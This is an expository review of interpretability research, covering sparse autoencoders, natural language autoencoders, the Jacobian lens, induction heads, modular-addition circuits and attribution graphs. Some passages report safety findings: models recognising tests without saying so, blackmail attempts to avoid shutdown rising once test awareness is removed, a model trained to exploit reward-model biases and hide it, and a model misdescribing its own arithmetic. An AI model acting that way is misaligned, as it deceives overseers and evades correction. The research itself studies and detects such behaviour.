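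The third test used a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks not used in training. Some harmless prompts were worded to look harmful, for example by asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request. The researchers expected a detector built from a few meaningful latents to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, which can pick up any accidental pattern in the training data.

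Instead, the linear probe generalized better. It scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the new ones, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. No single latent fit even the training data. About 20 latents together did, but they scored distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. A linear probe that used the SAE's reconstructions in place of the original activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, reports similar results on a wider range of datasets. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

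Defenders of SAEs reply that such tests use them for the wrong job. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Peng and colleagues titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A linear probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is to detect, so it can't find something nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues made such a discovery when one of the SAE latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. This showed them that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. They also came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should have beaten the probe, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

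The reply is reasonable, but Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws in datasets with simpler methods, so SAEs aren't the only way to discover them. SAEs were also originally meant to find the network's real features, and a tool can suggest hypotheses without doing that. Work on SAEs continues with this more modest goal. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, still describe SAEs as a valuable tool and present a new version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

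### Translating an activation into sentences

A person or a model has to work out what each SAE latent means. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that produce words directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also compresses and reconstructs an activation, but uses ordinary text in place of the list of latent strengths.

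A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with an activation from that model in place of one token's embedding, and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, converts the description into a vector. The closer this vector is to the original activation, the higher the verbaliser's reward.

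Without preparation the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then improved the verbaliser, while the reconstructor learned from the verbaliser's latest descriptions. The researchers measured progress by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

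A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect reconstructor would score 1. The summaries alone gave 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8.

The researchers used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began, often before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they found them.

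In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a sum whose answer was 491, and a rigged calculator returned 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence an answer, supported this.

NLAs also gave evidence that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses showed awareness by this measure, and on seven of those ten no response mentioned it openly. Two of 50 real coding sessions (4%) also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. These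 percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but they do not measure how strongly the model expected a test. In one scenario the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it, because the 50 tokens mostly missed the relevant passage.

### Why a readable description may be wrong

An NLA's training rewards descriptions that lead the reconstructor to the right vector, whether or not they are true, and a false detail on the right theme can help with that. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. False claims about the text were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the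 reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

These checks all concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. But NLAs are attractive for their claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which can't be checked that way. One way to test these claims is to intervene on the model. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally completed the couplet with "rabbit", and the descriptions at the line break mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The steering succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This supports the claim that the activation carried a plan for the rhyme,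 but not everything else in the description, which also contained invented lines of verse.

The two models might also have developed a private code, in which the reconstructor interprets words differently from a human reader. There is little sign of this so far, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly.

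A harder problem is that the verbaliser has knowledge of its own. In one experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit supposed biases in the models that score its answers, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause of its behaviour without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the NLA had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the biases in training. This helps an investigator but makes the experiment a weaker test of translation, because the verbaliser could have supplied part of the explanation from its own knowledge instead of reading it from the activation.

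### The Jacobian lens

The other method doesn't involve a model that writes. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. It is based on the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final residual stream changes when one nudges each number at an earlier layer. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts and over the current and all later token positions, which gives one matrix J for each layer. They then read an activation h as

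lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the vector, W is the model's own table for converting a final vector into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and treats an intermediate vector as if it were already a final one, which works poorly in early layers. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from its use in one particular sentence.

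For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the lens, so the researchers could replace only the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component, which changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the answers directly took effect only in later layers, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had the number, and that the first swap didn't work simply because the "spider" direction contained some "8".

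The researchers compare the lens directions to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain, a small store of information that many specialised processes can read. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. The directions account for at most about 10% of the variance in activations, but have a disproportionately large effect on some tasks. The researchers built vectors for unspoken concepts such as "spider" without using the lens, then split each vector into a part along a few lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer to 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger remainder changed 28%. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, swapping it changed only 6% of the answers.

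Other tasks hardly depended on these directions. When the model was given a Spanish passage and asked to name an author in that language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. "Spanish" was among the top words in the lens in both cases. A word in the readout may therefore be accurate even if the model isn't using it for the task, and linear probes have the same limitation.

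The researchers also used the lens to look for unspoken reasoning in safety tests. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as the model read the emails. Removing the directions for these and related words reduced the share of responses that called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model didn't attempt blackmail, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

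The lens can't produce a made-up story as an NLA can, but readers have to interpret its list of words themselves. For example, "damn" appeared in the readout when Sonnet 4.5 was told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying a sentence. The researchers tentatively interpret this as a reaction to failing, but acknowledge that the instruction alone might have caused it. The lens also works only with concepts that are single tokens, gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and misses reasoning that does not pass through these directions, which might include a practised form of deception.

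Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement called the J++ lens. In the original lens, some token positions add very noisy Jacobians to the average. The new version groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and combines these Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

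Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. In one of the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda reproduces some of the findings on an open model. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that an attempt on a much older and smaller model failed.

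## Algorithms recovered from small networks, and whether retraining yields the same one

Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens describe what a network represents at some internal point, but not how it computes an answer from that representation. Researchers have worked out nearly the whole procedure only in small networks that do simple tasks. The standard examples are continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in a text and adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Small networks also take little compute to retrain, which makes them useful for testing whether training produces the same algorithm each time.

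### Continuing a repeated pattern

Suppose a text mentions "Priya Okafor" and later says "Priya" again. A language model can predict "Okafor" even if it never met the name in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers do this. If each name is one token, the steps are:

1. At "Okafor", a head in the earlier layer puts most of its weight on the position just before. It copies the information "the previous token was Priya" into the residual stream at "Okafor".
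2. At the second "Priya", a head in the later layer computes a query that matches any key containing "the previous token was Priya". The key at "Okafor" contains this because of step 1, so that position gets most of the weight.
3. The later head copies "Okafor" from that position into the current stream, which raises the logit for "Okafor".

Researchers call the later head an induction head. It implements the rule that "A B … A" continues with "B", for any A and B. An ordinary one-layer model can't implement this rule, because a head computes each key from a single position. Without an earlier head, the key at "Okafor" would contain no information about "Priya".

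The weights of large models are much harder to trace, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads in them by behaviour. They give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. To count as an induction head, a head must attend during the repeat to the token that followed the current one the first time, and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on which words usually go together.

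Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads produce much of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this improvement as the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the drop grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. A drop of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

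Something else might have caused both changes, so the researchers also altered the architecture. They let each head mix the key at each position with the key from the previous position, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no such ablations for their largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlational.

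Later results depend on what counts as in-context learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models predict synthetic token sequences. Disabling the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several solved examples of a task, and found that "function vector" heads mattered more. The output of these heads represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". In larger models, removing induction heads did little more harm than removing random heads. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so simple copying may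 be a step towards the more abstract ability.

Theory also gives some reason to expect induction heads to recur. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that its weights move within only 19 dimensions during training, and found in experiments that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

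### Adding numbers by rotation

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero at some number P, as the hours do at 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do it with P = 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

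The network's embedding places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/P. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine them according to two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last set of weights gives every candidate answer c a logit made of terms of the form

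cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 8 + 7 on a 12-hour clock, with k = 1, so that each hour is 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.866. The number 7 is at 210°, with a cosine of −0.866 and a sine of −0.5. The identities give

cosine of the sum = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

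sine of the sum = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock, and 8 + 7 is indeed 3 on a clock.

The answer 3 gets a logit of 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.866. Adding a second frequency widens the gap. With k = 5, each hour is 150°, and 2 and 4 get −0.866. The two frequencies together give 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours, and the next-highest answers are now 1 and 5, with 1 each. With P = 113, a single frequency would put the right answer ahead by only 0.0015. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

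Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account with ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the rest seems to have been noise. If the account is right, the final weights should use only ten directions in the MLP activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and deleting them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from sines and cosines of a single frequency, which raised the loss by only 3%.

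The account also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the circuit's development by measuring how well the network did with only its five frequencies. The circuit formed gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came as weight decay, a training pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers.

How do neurons that add up their inputs manage to multiply cosines? He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, answer this for a two-layer network. Each neuron's input weights follow a cosine wave with some offset φ, and its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency with offset 2φ. Their theory uses neurons that square their input, which makes the algebra easier than with ReLU. Leaving out constants, such a neuron adds this to the logit for c:

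(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² × cos(wc + 2φ)

Multiplied out, this contains a useful term, whose value doesn't depend on φ, and other terms that do. Training spreads the offsets evenly around the circle, so the other terms cancel when the network adds up many neurons. What remains is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c))

He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among noisy neurons. The vote is imperfect because the factor on the left makes the signal weaker for some pairs than for others. Expanding the formula also shows smaller peaks at the wrong answers 2a and 2b.

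### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) concluded that networks can learn different algorithms for the same sums. They trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some seemed to use the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which represents the two numbers as points on a circle and adds their angles. Zhong and Liu's team called this the clock. Others used what the team called the pizza, which averages the two points instead.

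On the 12-hour clock, the average of 8 and 7 is (−0.683, −0.683), a point inside the circle at 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, so the answer is again 3. A network can do the doubling without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

The pizza fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The average of 8 and 2 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 7 and 1, although the first pair should give 10 and the second 8. Pairs that are nearly opposite produce a weak signal. The two methods therefore predict different logits:

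clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues tested these formulas on a network whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. For each of its three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 33% of the sums right with only one circle and 91% with all three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. In a network with ordinary attention, the logits for correct answers depended much less on the distance between a and b, as the clock formula predicts.

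Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the researchers increased the share of learned attention relative to uniform attention. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks may have used both methods at once. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The rest may still have used related algorithms, because an embedding that mixes several frequencies could also fail the test.

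In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) looked for a common algorithm across a wider family of tasks. They trained networks to combine two elements, a and b, of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. They proposed that a network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and scores each candidate answer c by how closely its matrix matches the product. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the algorithm Nanda and colleagues found is a special case.

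This description seemed to fit all the networks trained, which covered two architectures and seven groups, with four random starts each. But each group has several suitable families of matrices, and the networks learned different ones. Fifty networks trained on the reorderings of five objects differed in which families they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks learn the same general method with different particular features.

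Researchers dispute even the general method. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. It was based on cosets, which are sets of elements that a subgroup treats as equivalent, such as the odd numbers or the even numbers. Researchers who had closely examined the internals of the same kind of network had therefore reached two incompatible explanations.

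### How abstract the shared algorithm is

McCracken and colleagues argue that the variants in modular addition share one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem breaks a large modular problem into smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

In the approximate version, each frequency narrows down the answer without giving an exact remainder. For 8 + 7, k = 1 gives positive logits to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and k = 5 gives them to 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10. Only 1, 3 and 5 get positive logits from both frequencies, and 3 has the highest total. The clock and pizza algorithms compute each frequency's logits differently, but both add them up in this way.

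In a 2025 follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that even the difference between clocks and pizzas is smaller than it seemed. They downloaded the trained networks of Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons for one frequency at a time. In the supposed clock network, these inputs formed the same flat disc that defines a pizza. They conclude that a true clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

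This is good evidence that the two networks combine their inputs similarly up to that point, but not that they are alike throughout, since Zhong and colleagues found that the networks' outputs depend on a − b to very different degrees. A network with a different architecture, which receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, doesn't produce the disc. It forms a torus (a doughnut shape) in four dimensions, and the disc is a projection of that torus.

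Whether retraining gives "the same algorithm" therefore depends on what has to match:

| What has to match | Do separately trained networks agree? |
|---|---|
| The answers | Yes, if training succeeds |
| Periodic features that jointly single out the answer | Yes, in nearly all the networks McCracken and colleagues tested |
| The way the network combines a and b | Partly, and the extent is in dispute |
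| The particular frequencies | No |

The description in the second row is abstract but still testable, because it would not fit a network that memorised every sum or carried digits as people do on paper. McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and most of the networks kept their full accuracy, though the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. They also predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and found that it did over several orders of magnitude.

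The part of the theory about approximate cosets adds less because, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, any neuron with a sinusoidal response satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. The substantive finding is that the neurons are sinusoidal. The prediction about the number of frequencies fails for networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which use every available frequency, as He and colleagues' network did, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

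*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to compare algorithms without describing them. It treats two algorithms as equivalent if their implementations are equivalent, and tests this by measuring how similar the networks' representations are. The method avoids arguments about names such as "clock" and "pizza", but its result depends on which differences between representations the measure ignores.

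Two papers from 2026 also help explain the pattern in the table. In the first, He and colleagues show that frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The winner is the one that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights, so the random initial weights decide which frequencies a network ends up with. The second, *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, examines why networks learn periodic features when they could represent the task in other ways, and attributes this to statistics of the training data that dominate the early updates. If that is right, the task determines the kind of feature a network learns, and chance only selects the frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a very different sort of network,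 an image generator that had learned to add pictures of numbers.

### What does not carry over to large models

Modular addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can run the network on every possible input and know the correct answers and the relevant mathematics in advance. The network also has only one task, which Nanda and colleagues say it solves with a single circuit. Even so, their analysis took a great deal of manual work, and large models use many more circuits on much harder tasks. Some of the same mechanisms may still appear in large models. For instance, the addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also track periodic waves. But finding such a mechanism in a large model does not show that it performs the whole computation, even though it does in the small network.

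Researchers also use different evidence to judge whether large models agree. For modular addition, they compared weights, activations and the effects of ablations across many retrained networks. In large language models, they usually count two heads as induction heads because both pass the same behavioural test, but the heads could pass it in different ways.

Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model many times to check whether it learns the same algorithm. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) studies this question by comparing the attention patterns of heads in language models that started from different random weights. It warns against treating a circuit from a single model as definitive. In its example, a circuit found in a model trained on data about a disease may reflect the model's random starting weights rather than the disease, unless the circuit recurs after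 retraining.

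## Tracing a computation through a large language model

Nobody has explained a large language model as completely as the small networks that do modular addition, but researchers can use circuit tracing to investigate which internal steps led a model to a particular word on a particular prompt. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output. Anthropic published the current version of the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

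### Building the graph

The MLP layers are the main obstacle. One concept in the residual stream can affect many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so it is hard to tell how much that concept contributed to a later one. A sparse autoencoder doesn't help, because it describes only one point in the network. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which take the same input as an MLP layer and learn to predict its output from a few active features.

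Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the strengths of that layer's features, ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output, and E and D are tables of learned weights. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training balances prediction error against sparsity, as it does for an SAE. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

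Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives a "replacement model", built from features and the original attention heads, that roughly approximates the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models' top choices for the next token matched 50% of the time. There is no reason to expect a closer match for Haiku, because its transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, against 11.5% for the smaller model.

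A copy that so often gives a different answer can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the stream.
2. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence later features but have no inputs and no interpretation.
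3. They freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values. The only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold.
4. They compute how much each active feature contributed to each later one. This is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight, which measures how well its output, carried forward through the frozen attention, matches what the later feature reads.
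5. They prune the nodes and edges that had little direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.
6. They group features with related roles by hand into "supernodes".
7. They change those features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

With these corrections, the copy reproduces the original's outputs on that prompt exactly. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the graph. They are meant to reduce the computation to sums. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to an "Austin" feature, a "capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to the same feature, and an error node contributes −0.3. The "Austin" feature then receives 2 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.9, of which 2 comes from "Texas".

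### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activated features that promote the word "Austin". Some Dallas features also fed the Austin features directly, so a memorised link contributed to the answer too.

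The researchers then tested the graph on Haiku itself by setting one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its original value. They had fixed the labels and groups before they saw the results. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the group for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the group for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

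The most informative test replaced the middle step. The researchers first ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the graph had the same shape, with California instead of Texas and Sacramento instead of Austin. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Dallas was still in the prompt and the direct route still favoured Austin, so the answer must have depended heavily on the middle step. The later stages also seem to work for whichever state they receive, much as the later layers of Sonnet 4.5 gave the right number of legs when researchers replaced "spider" with "ant". Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, all with substitutes that were not US states.

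The inhibition tests put the model in an artificial state by giving transcoder features negative activations, which can't occur in normal use. The tests are therefore better evidence of which features affect which others than of how large those effects usually are.

### Rhymes, sums and line breaks

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for planning in rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku started the second line. Changing these features at the line break altered the last word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". When the researchers injected a word in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of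 cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the features.

For 36 + 59, the graph showed parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". Another used only the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" promoted answers ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92, so this account is incomplete. When asked how it had reached 95, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one rather than these parallel paths.

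A feature like "6 plus 9" is necessary because no feature can detect a sum in one step. Its input is a contribution g from one number plus a contribution h from the other. For any such feature,

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If the feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right is too. With a threshold of zero, the feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not make 5. So the network first needs features for particular pairs, which it can then combine. The network also uses these features outside arithmetic problems. The "6 plus 9" feature was active when Haiku predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing that feature with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

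*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) starts from a graph but develops a different kind of explanation. It examines how Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. In its example, the current line has 42 characters out of about 50, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line. Because the model receives text as tokens rather than characters, it has to keep a count of the characters in the line.

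The graph contained features for the number of characters so far in the line, the width of earlier lines, the space remaining and the next word. Ten features represented the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. For most counts, two neighbouring features were active, one weakening as the other strengthened. This overlap led the researchers to suspect that the features were approximating something continuous. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. Replacing the part of an activation in those dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

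An attention head can compare the count with the width because both lie on curves. If they lay on straight lines, a dot product would only multiply them and would not peak where they match. The head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before this rotation, the cosine between matching counts and widths was at most about 0.25. Inside the head it reached nearly 1, so the head attended strongly to the previous line break when the current line was almost full. One head couldn't tell 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets could together.

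Gurnee and colleagues say that features impose a "complexity tax" because they split one continuous quantity into many pieces. The geometric account is simpler, but it took a lot of work, and the researchers had to know which quantity to look for. They had first tried probes and patching without a graph and made little progress, partly because they probed for the wrong quantities.

### How closely the graph matches the model

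Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. When they made the same changes in the corrected copy and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The interventions in the case studies are a more lenient test, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. These interventions therefore support the outline of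 an account, such as the step through Texas, much better than the individual edges in the graph.

Freezing attention also leaves out why the model attends to one word rather than another. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Induction heads, which researchers had already worked out in small models, would explain this. Similarly, when the model chooses "1945" from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph leads back to the right option without showing how the model identified it as right. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. One remedy is to divide each attention score among pairs of features, one from each of the two positions the score connects. This helped Gurnee and colleagues find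 the heads that detect the end of a line, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

Some graphs fail for other reasons. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when a feature's absence explains the answer.

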